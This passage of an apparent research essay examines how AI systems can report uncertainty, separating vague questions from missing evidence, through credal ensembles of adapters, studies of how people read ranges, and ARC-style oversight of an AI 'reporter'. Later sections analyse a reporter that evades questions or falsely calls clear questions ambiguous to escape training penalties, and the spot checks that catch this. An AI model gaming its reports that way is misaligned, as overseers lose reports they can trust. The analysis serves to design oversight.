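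There is already some evidence that it helps to separate how much answers vary between readings of a question from how much they vary within a single reading. *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models* (Ziletti and D'Ambrosi, 2026) studies questions put to medical databases, such as how many patients over 18 have atopic dermatitis. "Over 18" could refer to a patient's age now or at diagnosis. The method collects several answers for each reading and measures both kinds of variation.

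The test used five models and 300 AmbigQA questions, with readings that people had written. Among the questions whose answers varied a lot overall, accuracy was 57% when the answers were stable within each reading and 21% when they weren't. Measuring only the total variation could not have separated these two groups.

Getting a model to supply the readings itself is harder. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't capture ambiguity if the model doesn't recognise an alternative answer. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) give the example of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one, but a model that knows only one of the films will find only one answer. A narrow set of answers can therefore also result from ignorance.

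Tang and colleagues check a model's list of answers by having the model write a clarified question for each one and then answer that question afresh. They keep an answer only if the model reliably returns to it. This removes many invented alternatives, but it can't recover any that the model left out at the start. The method also treats two clarifications as equivalent if they have the same answer. For the half-replaced chair, the strict and middle definitions both give "no", so the method would merge them. An overseer who cares about the difference will still need both definitions when the next chair has had only 30% of its parts replaced.

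Another check would be to find which words make a range wide. *XU-RS* (2026) does this for language models that assign probability to sets of possible answers. The width should depend mainly on a phrase such as "the same chair" if it comes from vagueness, and on the description of the evidence if it comes from ignorance.

Every question should also include the request for definitions, because models may not mention a difficulty that they can identify when asked. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) found that GPT-4.1 labelled 75.5% of ambiguous questions as ambiguous when asked to judge them, though it also labelled about half of the unambiguous ones that way. When it had to answer the questions instead, it asked for clarification only 0.3% of the time.

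## A language model that answers only when its versions agree

Engineers can train several versions of a language model and compare the probabilities they give, instead of prompting a model for lower and upper probabilities. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026) presents such a system. It gives a single answer only if that answer does clearly better than its rivals across all the versions. Otherwise it returns a list of answers.

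### Five versions of one model

Training a whole language model five times would take a lot of computation, so Manchingal and colleagues keep one model's weights fixed and train five LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that alter its output. Each adapter takes about an hour to train on one graphics processor. The adapters for a dataset all learn from the same pool of training questions, but they differ in which parts of the network they alter, how many weights they add, how fast they learn, and which random sample of the questions they see. An engineer could reasonably have made any of these choices, and the data don't show which is best.

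The credal set is the convex hull of the five versions' probability functions, so an answer's lower and upper probabilities are the smallest and largest that any version gives it. The system then applies interval dominance, dropping an answer if its upper probability is below another answer's lower probability. If one answer is left, the system gives it. Otherwise it returns all the remaining answers.

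Suppose three versions answer "What is the capital of Australia?"

| | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Version 2 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Version 3 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Lower and upper probability | 0.55 and 0.70 | 0.20 and 0.35 | 0.05 and 0.15 |

Canberra's lower probability, 0.55, is above the upper probabilities of both other cities, so the system answers "Canberra". If version 3 had given Canberra 0.30, Sydney 0.60 and Melbourne 0.10, Canberra's lower probability would be 0.30. The system would rule out Melbourne, whose upper probability of 0.10 is below 0.30, but not Sydney, whose upper probability is 0.60, so it would return "Canberra or Sydney". Canberra would still have the highest average probability across the three versions, 0.53 to Sydney's 0.38, but the average would not show that one version favoured Sydney.

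The rule is stricter than requiring every version to rank the same answer first. If version 3 had given Canberra 0.34 and the other two cities 0.33 each, every version would rank Canberra first. But Sydney's 0.35 on version 2 is higher than Canberra's 0.34 on version 3, so the system would still return both.

### Different words for the same answer

For multiple-choice questions, the system applies the rule to the first word or part-word of the answer, which is nearly always the letter of an option. This works badly for open questions. In one example, a passage about Diwali says that families prepare special holiday meals, and the question asks what they make for the event. Three versions favoured an answer beginning with "special" and two favoured "Special". The probability of the lower-case word ranged from 0.03 to 0.94 across the versions, and the rule left four possible first words even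 though the versions agreed about the answer.

For open questions, the system therefore writes out complete answers and groups them by meaning:

- it merges answers that differ only in capitals, punctuation or articles;
- it asks every version whether two answers to the question mean the same, and groups them only if every version rates "yes" at least as likely as "no";
- it adds up the probabilities that each version gives to the answers in a group.

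In the Diwali example, five wordings formed a single group, whose total probability ranged from 0.78 to 0.87, and the system gave the correct answer.

Some probability always remains on answers that the system never writes out. In the example, this missing share was 13% to 22%, depending on the version. The system adds each version's missing share to that version's probability for every group, since any of it might belong there, and uses the results to find the upper probabilities. To give a single answer, the system also requires the winning group's lower probability to be at least as large as the largest missing share.

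The system sometimes groups answers incorrectly. Manchingal and colleagues inspected 40 cases in which a group seemed to mix right and wrong answers. In 31, the marking was wrong, for instance because it did not accept "Five" for "5". In seven, the system had merged answers that differed in detail, such as "a friend of his" and "a man named Stephens". For a vague question, this could hide a distinction the overseer needs, such as that between "the same chair" and "the same chair apart from the legs".

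### How often it answers, and how often it is right

The experiments used Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which are small and by now old. OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge are multiple-choice tests with four options. CoQA contains questions about a passage, and TriviaQA contains general-knowledge questions with or without a passage. The experiments used 500 questions for each multiple-choice test and 250 for each of the others. The table gives the range over the three models.

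| Test | Questions given a single answer | Single answers that were right | Average number of answers returned | Returned set includes the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 83–91% | 95–98% | 1.2–1.3 | 96–98% |
| ARC-Challenge | 73–89% | 91–93% | 1.1–1.5 | 89–93% |
| CoQA | 31–48% | 91–96% | 2.5–5.9 | 87–90% |
| TriviaQA without passage | 24–46% | 95–96% | 2.8–7.2 | 76–88% |
| TriviaQA with passage | 1–6% | 94–100% | 2.5–6.4 | 86–91% |

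The single answers are much more reliable than the models' answers in general. The system's top answer was right for only 56% to 77% of all TriviaQA questions when no passage was given.

The last row shows that, with a passage, the system almost never gave a single answer, even though its top answer was right for 76% to 86% of questions. One version had learned to copy the lower-case style of the training answers while the others used capitals, and about 80% of the probability stayed on answers that the system never wrote out. The system can therefore return a list because of formatting, even when there is no doubt about the facts.

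In practice, the rule acted almost exactly like a threshold of one half, although Manchingal and colleagues present it as having no threshold to tune. On 2,250 open-ended test questions, it differed only nine times from "answer if the lower probability is at least 0.5". If every version gives an answer a probability above one half, no rival can reach one half on any version, so the system always gives that answer. It can in principle also answer when some versions give the answer one half or less.

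To see whether the system would stop answering when its evidence was bad, they replaced the CoQA passages with ones that didn't support the answer. The share of questions with a single answer fell from 31–48% to 4–8%, and only 11 of the 37 single answers that remained across the three models were right. Most of the fall came from a rise in the missing share of probability, from 36–51% to 73–88%. Each version spread its probability over many wordings, which mattered more than contradictions between versions. When they changed a supporting fact on OpenBookQA, the share of questions with a single answer fell from 87–92% to 65–71%, and 89–96% of those answers were still right.

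They also compared the system with semantic entropy, a method that samples several answers from one model (16 here), groups them by meaning and measures how widely they are spread. Each method answered the 80% of questions it ranked as safest. On CoQA, the credal system was right on 82.5% to 85% of them, and the better of two forms of semantic entropy on 75.5% to 78%. But semantic entropy used the original model, which hadn't been trained on CoQA questions. Averaging the same five adapters gives a fairer comparison. With the better of two ways of ranking the questions, the average scored 79% to 84.5% on CoQA, and on TriviaQA with a passage it did better than the credal system for all three models. This suggests that much of the gain comes from training several versions, and less from keeping their probabilities separate. The credal rule adds a way to decide when to return a list and how long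 to make it.

### Adding more versions

A sixth version could lower an answer's smallest probability or raise its largest, but could never do the reverse. For a fixed list of possible answers, adding versions can therefore only widen the ranges, and an answer that has survived can't drop out. In a test with Llama on CoQA, the first word settled 39% of questions with two versions and 27% with five. (When the system writes out whole answers, a new version also changes which answers are on the list, so the share of single answers can rise.)

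The width of these ranges is hard to interpret because it grows as an engineer trains more adapters, whereas ranges estimated from raters' votes narrow as the votes accumulate. Two systems' ranges are therefore comparable only if the systems have the same number of versions.

Manchingal and colleagues think that five versions are too few and make the ranges too narrow. They tested only short answers and didn't measure which differences between the adapters matter. A more basic limitation is that all five versions share one underlying model, so they can agree on its mistakes. Using different models would help detect some of these mistakes. According to *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), even among the 5% of answers that were least uncertain by a model's own scores, other models disagreed more with the wrong answers than with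 the right ones. But no collection of models reveals everything its members don't know. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) divides a model's reducible error into a part that such a collection can detect and a part that it can't.

### What the versions disagree about

The five versions differ in training choices, and their disagreement shows how much an answer depends on those choices. Here the credal set represents thin evidence. A version that favours Sydney is wrong, and better training might correct it. It isn't using "capital" in a different but acceptable sense.

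A set's meaning always depends on what its makers varied. *The Geometry of Creative Variability* (Garces Arias, Rodemann and Heumann, 2025) builds credal sets from measures of how much stories written from the same prompt differ. Between 39% and 72% of the variation in a model's measures came from the sampling settings the researchers had chosen, so the sets describe those settings as much as the prompts.

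Versions that differ only in training choices may also agree about a question that has no determinate answer. Suppose the training data include many half-replaced chairs, and the raters called 80% of them "the same chair". All five versions will learn a probability near 0.8, and the system will answer "yes" with a narrow range. If the raters had split evenly, the system would probably return "yes or no", as it would for a fair coin. Manchingal and colleagues acknowledge that a question can remain ambiguous even when all the adapters agree.

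One of their own tests shows how training can produce agreement. The Gemma system settled on a single response for 97% of harmful requests, compared with 38% of ordinary ones, because safety training had made refusal the unanimous response to the harmful ones. Training on a labelling convention for borderline chairs could likewise produce agreement.

Versions may also agree because they share a model that has learned only one reading of the question, as could happen with the *Jungle Book* question. Tang and colleagues found that larger models could give more of the accepted answers to ambiguous questions, but even the strongest model they tested fell well short of giving all of them on average.

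Disagreement is also unreliable when several answers are right. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, give the example of a group of models that are each certain of a different answer. If those answers are equally good, the models disagree as much as possible, yet their average is exactly right. They tested this with three different models, counting how often each answer appears in Wikipedia to estimate the correct distribution. They scored how well disagreement ranks questions by the models' real error, with 0.5 being no better than chance. The scores were 0.85 to 0.87 on TriviaQA, 0.58 to 0.60 on AmbigQA and about 0.5 on MAQA.

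TriviaQA is supposed to have one answer per question, but Staliūnaitė and colleagues estimate that about 16% of its questions are ambiguous. Some of the lists the credal system returned on TriviaQA may therefore have been correct responses to unclear questions, and some of the answers counted as errors may have answered a different reading of the question.

### One version for each definition

Manchingal and colleagues vary the training choices and keep the same source of labels. For each version to embody one precisification, a designer would have to do the opposite:

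- collect labels for the same chairs under a written definition for each precisification, as with the toxic comments;
- train an adapter on each set of labels, with all the other settings identical;
- print each version's answer next to its definition.

The last step is necessary because interval dominance discards the definitions. If the strict, middle and loose versions gave a half-replaced chair 0.02, 0.03 and 0.97, the rule would return "yes or no", which ignorance can also produce. The rule would still be a useful test of determinacy, because it would give a single answer only if that answer was the most probable under every definition. This is close to the supervaluationist's condition for determinate truth.

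With one adapter per definition, a gap between two versions could still be an accident of training. A designer could train five adapters for each of three definitions. Training would take about 15 hours of processor time, and each question would require 15 runs of the model. Disagreement among the five strict versions would then indicate instability, and a gap between the strict and loose groups would indicate vagueness. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi, whose method separates the same two kinds of variation, recommend sending unstable answers to a human reviewer and asking the user to clarify vague questions.

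Some evidence suggests that adapters can preserve different ways of labelling. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), separate adapters for individual raters preserved each person's habits better than a single adapter given the identity of the rater to imitate. The shared adapter may have learned an average of the raters' habits. But separate training isn't always needed. *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* (2025) uses one shared network to generate the adapters, and training them separately gave no better results on a dataset of hate speech about Brexit.

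Learning a definition is harder than learning someone's habits. In *DefVerify*, Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024) trained two kinds of small language model on six hate-speech datasets, each with its own written definition, and repeated the training five times. They then tested the models on simple, clear examples, expecting at least 80% accuracy on anything a definition explicitly covered. The models did much worse on these examples than on the datasets' own test questions. One definition covered incitement to violence, incitement to hatred and insults to groups, but the models trained on that dataset did well only on incitement to violence. Another explicitly included attacks on dominant groups, such as men, but the models trained on that dataset missed many of them. Khurana and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the data but not the intended features. Today's models are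 far more capable, but they too can learn a shortcut that fits the labels.

The six datasets also contained different texts. To avoid this problem, the raters in our design should all label the same chairs. If the strict labels came from antiques and the loose ones from office furniture, the versions might differ because of the type of furniture rather than how strictly the raters judged sameness.

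Even with good labels, training on one phrase could go wrong in three ways. The strict version might learn to answer "no" to "Is it the same chair?" but still answer "no" to "Is it a different chair?", although a precisification that makes one false must make the other true. It might also assign a higher probability to someone having replaced parts, although the functions in the set should agree about plain facts. Or the adapters might change too little, so that every version keeps the underlying model's ordinary use of "same" and all of them give the same answer about a borderline chair.

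A designer can test for all three. The versions should give opposite answers about "same" and "different", agree about how many parts someone has replaced, and disagree about chairs that their definitions classify differently. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi's marking rule is useful for the last test. They count an answer as correct only if it is right for the reading that produced it, so a system that gives the same answer for every reading can't score well by luck.

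If a definition fits in a sentence, putting it in the prompt takes less work than training an adapter, and the overseer can read exactly what the model was given. Training makes more sense for a standard that people can apply but not state, such as an antiques dealer's sense of "original". But then there is no definition to show beside the answer, so the overseer has to rely on a label such as "as dealers use the word".

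## An overseer who is told "between 0 and 1"

Suppose an AI has assembled a small red object and put it on a plate. An overseer has to decide whether a shop may sell it, and asks, "Is it a strawberry?" The reporter answers, "Between 0 and 1."

At least four situations could produce this answer, and each calls for a different response. The overseer can get some idea of which one applies by asking a more definite question, such as whether the object's cells contain strawberry DNA.

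| Reason for the answer | Likely reply about the DNA | What the overseer should do |
|---|---|---|
| The system has no evidence about the object | "Between 0 and 1" again | Send a sample to a laboratory |
| Acceptable meanings of "strawberry" disagree | A definite yes or no | Decide which meaning matters for the sale |
| Versions of the model disagree about the facts | Yes from some versions, no from others | Wait, and test the versions on objects that people have already identified |
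| The reporter is evading the question | "Between 0 and 1" again, or an excuse | Refuse permission and investigate the reporter |

An AI may answer "between 0 and 1" because it has no evidence or because it is evading the question. An overseer can tell these apart more easily when the AI made the object itself, because a system that put the cells together one by one almost certainly has some evidence about what is in them. The same answer would be much less suspicious if the AI had been given the object by someone else.

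### Three ways to print one report

Suppose the reporter says "between 0 and 1" because it has three definitions of "strawberry" and each gives a different probability. It could print the probabilities as the interval "0 to 1", as the list "0, 0.9, 1", or as the table below.

| If a strawberry is anything that... | Probability that this is one |
|---|---|
| looks and tastes like a strawberry | 1 |
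| has cells with strawberry DNA | 0.9 |
| grew on a strawberry plant | 0 |

The interval is consistent with all four situations. The list, like the unlabelled values for the half-replaced chair, rules out total ignorance but not a disagreement about the facts. With the table, an overseer whose shop advertises farm-grown fruit can see that the answer is no. One who cares about DNA can see that a laboratory test might be worth paying for, because only the DNA row is still uncertain.

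The table's main disadvantage is its length. An overseer who asks a hundred questions about a plan won't study a hundred tables, so the reporter might print a one-line summary above each table, such as "No if it must have grown on a plant, otherwise probably yes". A vaguer phrase such as "possible" would be a poor substitute, because people use and understand that word for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%, according to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025).

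### How people read a range

Many readers will probably turn "between 0 and 1" into 0.5. Smithson (2015), in *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict*, reanalysed 8,665 responses from a study in 24 countries. People had read climate-report sentences containing words such as "likely" and given their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writers meant. About 75% of the best estimates were within 0.05 of the midpoint between the lowest and highest.

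The midpoint isn't always the sensible choice. In one of Smithson's examples, 45 of 100 trials succeed, 15 fail and 40 have unclear results. The success rate is between 0.45 and 0.85, with a midpoint of 0.65, but someone who counts only the clear trials gets 45/60, or 0.75. If every result is unclear, the range is 0 to 1, and counting only the clear trials gives 0/0, which is no estimate. For the object on the plate, giving no estimate is a better response than 0.5.

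Designers may also worry that overseers will stop trusting a reporter that gives ranges. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read about unemployment, tigers or global temperature. They saw either a single figure, the figure with a range, or the figure with a statement that it could be somewhat higher or lower. Average trust in the number, on a seven-point scale, was 4.5 for the figure alone, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the statement. On the BBC site, adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% had no detectable effect on trust.

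These results are encouraging for ranges that surround a central figure, but "between 0 and 1" has no central figure. The third experiment included a closer match, in which people read that unemployment had fallen "by between 17,000 and 215,000". This lowered trust in the number, though not in the civil servants who produced it. Another result is more worrying for a reporter that uses width to convey information. Halving or doubling a range did not significantly change how uncertain people rated the number. The researchers suggest that readers without context couldn't tell whether a range was wide.

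Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, ran a similar test with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care, and one version of the text added "range between 10% and 34%". At most, the range slightly lowered trust in the number, and it did not affect trust in the number's source. Saying only that the figure was uncertain, without giving a range, could lower both.

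Averages can hide opposite reactions. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier studies in which 25–49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

More trust isn't always better. An overseer should trust a reporter less if it often has no evidence, but not if it correctly says that a word is vague. These experiments didn't test whether readers could tell these two cases apart.

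### How people read a disagreement

A list such as "0, 0.9, 1" looks like a disagreement, and people tend to dislike disagreements more than vague estimates. In three studies, *Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999) compared two equally believable sources that contradicted each other with two that agreed on an equally informative but vague message. People generally preferred the vague sources and found them more credible, although preferences were nearly even when the outcome at stake was bad. Smithson's 2015 review lists Cabantous's 2007 study of insurers among those with the same general result.

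Zhu, Shou and colleagues (2025), in *Conflictive Uncertainty*, asked 100 people to imagine choices about a medicine, a gamble, a share and a pair of headphones, each with advice from two bloggers. For some participants, both bloggers put the chance of a good result at 30% to 70%, while for the rest, one blogger said 30% and the other said 70%. Participants rated the bloggers' credibility at an average of 41 out of 100 when they agreed and 24 when they didn't. They also valued the option less after conflicting advice, treating it as equivalent to a known chance of about 38%, compared with 45% when both bloggers gave the range.

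The researchers attribute the loss of credibility to the inference that, because there is only one truth, at least one of two contradictory sources must be wrong. That is reasonable for the bloggers but mistaken for a list of answers under different meanings, because all of them can be right. An overseer who makes this inference will distrust a reporter for giving an accurate list.

An explanation might prevent this. In another experiment with 240 people, Zhu and colleagues told some participants, after they had rated the conflicting sources, that both were doctors. The sources' credibility rating rose from 39 to 55, about the same as for the vague sources, and most of the difference in preference disappeared. Giving the information together with the conflicting advice worked less well. A note that the answers use different definitions might have a similar effect, but it would correct a different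 mistake, and these experiments didn't test it.

Seeing the details may also help a little. *Ambiguity and Conflict Aversion When Uncertainty Is in the Outcomes* (Smithson, Priest and colleagues, 2019) asked 470 people to choose between pairs of experts who had examined 20 artworks for forgeries. When given a summary, people preferred, by 65% to 35%, experts who were jointly unsure to experts who disagreed. When a table gave each expert's verdict on every work, the margin fell to 57% against 43%.

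But the table also made people more pessimistic. For the unsure experts, the share of estimates of the number of genuine works that were at the bottom of the possible range was about 30% after a summary and about 49% after a table. So the habit of taking the midpoint depends on the format. The table listed artworks, not definitions, so this result is only indirect evidence about a table of precisifications.

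The overseer may pay too much attention to rows that express certainty. Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker (2012) found that people give extra weight to sources that claim to be certain. In the strawberry table, the overseer might therefore focus on the first and last rows even if the DNA matters most.

Competition between products could make things worse. *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* reports that people treat conflicting estimates like a range when they compare either one with a smaller but certain reward, but strongly avoid the conflicting estimates when they have to choose between the two. Dan, Sanghvi and Levy (2023), in *Preference Reversal in Informationally-Conflicted Decisions*, describe choices of this kind, such as one between a pair of sources that say 25% and 75% and a range of 25% to 75%. A company that tried two reporters side by side might therefore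 choose the one that printed "0 to 1" over the one that printed "0, 0.9, 1", although the second is more informative.

None of these experiments used an AI reporter or a question without a determinate answer. In 2015 Smithson knew of no studies of reports such as "either 0.2 or 0.5", the form a list would take. A useful experiment would show overseers the same cases with the answers given as an interval, a list or a table, and measure how often they order a laboratory test that can't help.

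### Sixty-four functions for one question

The strawberry table has three rows because only one word in the question is vague. "Is it a fresh strawberry that is safe to eat?" has three vague words. If each has four precisifications, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations, and so up to 64 probability functions. The number may be smaller because some combinations make no sense. For example, "picked within the last three days" can't define "fresh" for a strawberry that never grew on a plant. With four vague words the limit would be 256, and with ten it would be more than a million.

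The reporter needs only 12 definitions and a forecast of the facts to calculate the answer for any of the 64 combinations. It can't just print 12 probabilities, because those don't determine the probability that all three words apply. If, on some combination, the object is fresh, a strawberry and safe with probability 0.8 each, the probability that it is all three could be anything from 0.4 to 0.8.

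A summary must therefore leave something out. Suppose the reporter knows all the facts and the object meets every definition except the one that requires a strawberry to have grown on a plant. The answer is then "no" for 16 combinations and "yes" for 48.

| Summary | What the overseer reads | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Range | "0 to 1" | Whether one combination says no, or 63 |
| Count | "Yes on 48 of 64" | Which definition causes the trouble |
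| Rule | "Yes, unless it must have grown on a plant" | Differences between definitions that happen to agree here |

The count is the most misleading, because it looks like a probability of 0.75. It also depends on how finely somebody has divided the meanings. Adding "grew on a plant outdoors" and "grew on a plant in soil" to the list would lower the count to 48 of 96 without any change in the object.

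The rule is the best of the three when the answers are all yes or no and only one or two definitions matter. When many probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the answer it requires becomes long, and the reporter has to round or group them.

Another method is to start with the usual definition of each word and change one word at a time, which takes 10 calculations instead of 64. This can miss combined effects. Suppose the shop may sell anything that is "a strawberry or a sweet", and the object counts as both on the usual definitions. Making one definition stricter leaves the answer at yes, but making both stricter may change it to no.

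The overseer can also shorten the report by settling some definitions before the reporter writes it. If the overseer uses the definitions of "fresh" and "safe" in food regulations, only the four meanings of "strawberry" remain. The report then omits the answers under other definitions of "fresh" and "safe", which may not matter for a shop that has to follow the regulations.

### Calling a clear question ambiguous

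A reporter that isn't penalized on ambiguous questions has an incentive to call every question ambiguous. Suppose the overseer asks the clear question "Did anyone swap the object overnight?" and the reporter's probability for "yes" is 0.7. An honest answer has an expected Brier penalty of 0.21. If the trainer accepts the reporter's claim that the question is ambiguous without checking it, the penalty is zero, so making that claim is better for the reporter than any honest answer short of complete certainty.

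A small penalty for answering "ambiguous" doesn't solve this. With a penalty of 0.09, the reporter would still do better to answer "ambiguous" whenever its probability was between 0.1 and 0.9. The overseer would then read "ambiguous" as a statement about the concept when it meant that the reporter was unsure of the facts.

ARC's forgiving penalty has a partial defence, because a person decides whether an answer is clearly worse than an alternative. But a reporter could still gain by persuading that person that the case is unclear, and another of ARC's proposals might help it do so. Christiano and colleagues would train an AI critic to point out how a human judgement might be wrong. They accept that the person may often make no judgement, provided that enough confident cases remain. This protects honest reporters from bad labels, but every doubt the critic raises also removes a penalty. The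 critic should therefore not share the reporter's rewards, and the trainer should check whether the doubtful cases are mostly ones the reporter would have got wrong.

Spot checks are a more direct remedy. If the trainer investigates one in 20 claims of ambiguity and fines the reporter for false ones, a fine above 5 is enough, because the expected fine for a false claim is then more than 5/20 = 0.25, the largest expected penalty for an honest answer. The method works only if somebody can find out whether the question was clear and the reporter can't predict which claims the trainer will check.

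The table of definitions also makes evasion harder. To call the question about the swap ambiguous, the reporter would have to print two acceptable meanings of "swap" that give different answers. It might invent a strange meaning, but the overseer could reject it, which isn't possible when the reporter gives only an interval.

Ulmer and colleagues describe research in which speakers hedged to limit their responsibility for a claim. They also describe findings that confident speakers lost credibility when they turned out to be wrong, while trust in speakers who hedged was more resilient. A reporter trained on overseers' approval could also learn to hedge, without intending to hide anything.

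### Where the strawberry came from

As with the rebuilt chair, ARC leaves "Is it a strawberry?" open and asks why the object is the way it is. A garden strawberry has its properties because it grew on a strawberry plant. If an AI assembled the object from atoms by methods that people don't understand, Christiano and colleagues would accept an explanation such as "something beyond your ken happened".

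"Strawberry plant" is vague too, because the AI might have built a plant with the right DNA. The overseer would then ask where the plant came from. An ordinary plant grew from the seed of an earlier plant, and so on back to one that was alive before the AI did anything unusual. Nobody doubts that this earlier plant was a strawberry plant.

This works well against evasion, because "ambiguous" is a plausible answer to "Is it a strawberry?" but a poor one to "Did it grow on a plant that came from a seed?" The overseer also has to read only a few answers instead of a 64-row table.

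However, the overseer must ask about every step. Suppose the AI took a few cells from an old garden plant that was undoubtedly a strawberry, multiplied them in a tank and printed them in the shape of a fruit. If the overseer asked only whether the object came from an old plant, the answer would be "yes", even though the steps in between were far from normal.

Where something came from may also be the wrong question. A customer with an allergy needs to know which proteins the object contains, and the history of its seeds would not help. The general lesson of ARC's example is to find a determinate question that is relevant to the decision, whether or not it is about origins.

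Sometimes no such question can replace the original one, as with the promise to return the same chair. If a contract promises "strawberries", the buyer and seller or a court must decide what the word covers.

### Who writes the list of definitions

The reporter shouldn't make the final decision about which definitions count, even though it may have more information about the object than anybody else. It could add a strange definition to make a clear question look ambiguous, or leave out a definition that gives an unwelcome answer. It should still be able to suggest definitions, because it may have information that people haven't considered.

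Another of ARC's examples shows why. The overseers believe that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, while the AI knows about viruses. If ten people catch flu at a party, Christiano and colleagues would ideally want the reporter to say that miasma was present, because something real makes people fall ill together and "miasma" is the overseers' word for it. If somebody had poisoned the guests instead, the reporter should say no. Overseers who wrote the list on their own might include only "foul air", which would give the wrong answer about the flu.

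The overseer knows what the decision is for, so is better placed to choose. But overseers can have interests too. A shop that supervises its own AI has a reason to leave out "grew on a strawberry plant", so customers or a food regulator should be able to put it back. When the question is whether a patient is still "healthy", the patient should have a say.

Whoever writes the list should finish it before seeing the reporter's answers. Otherwise they could too easily drop the one definition that would block a sale. Since "acceptable definition" has borderline cases of its own, people will sometimes disagree about what belongs on the list, and the report can mark those rows as disputed. If a new kind of object makes the list inadequate, whoever wrote it can add a definition, record the date and rerun the earlier cases.
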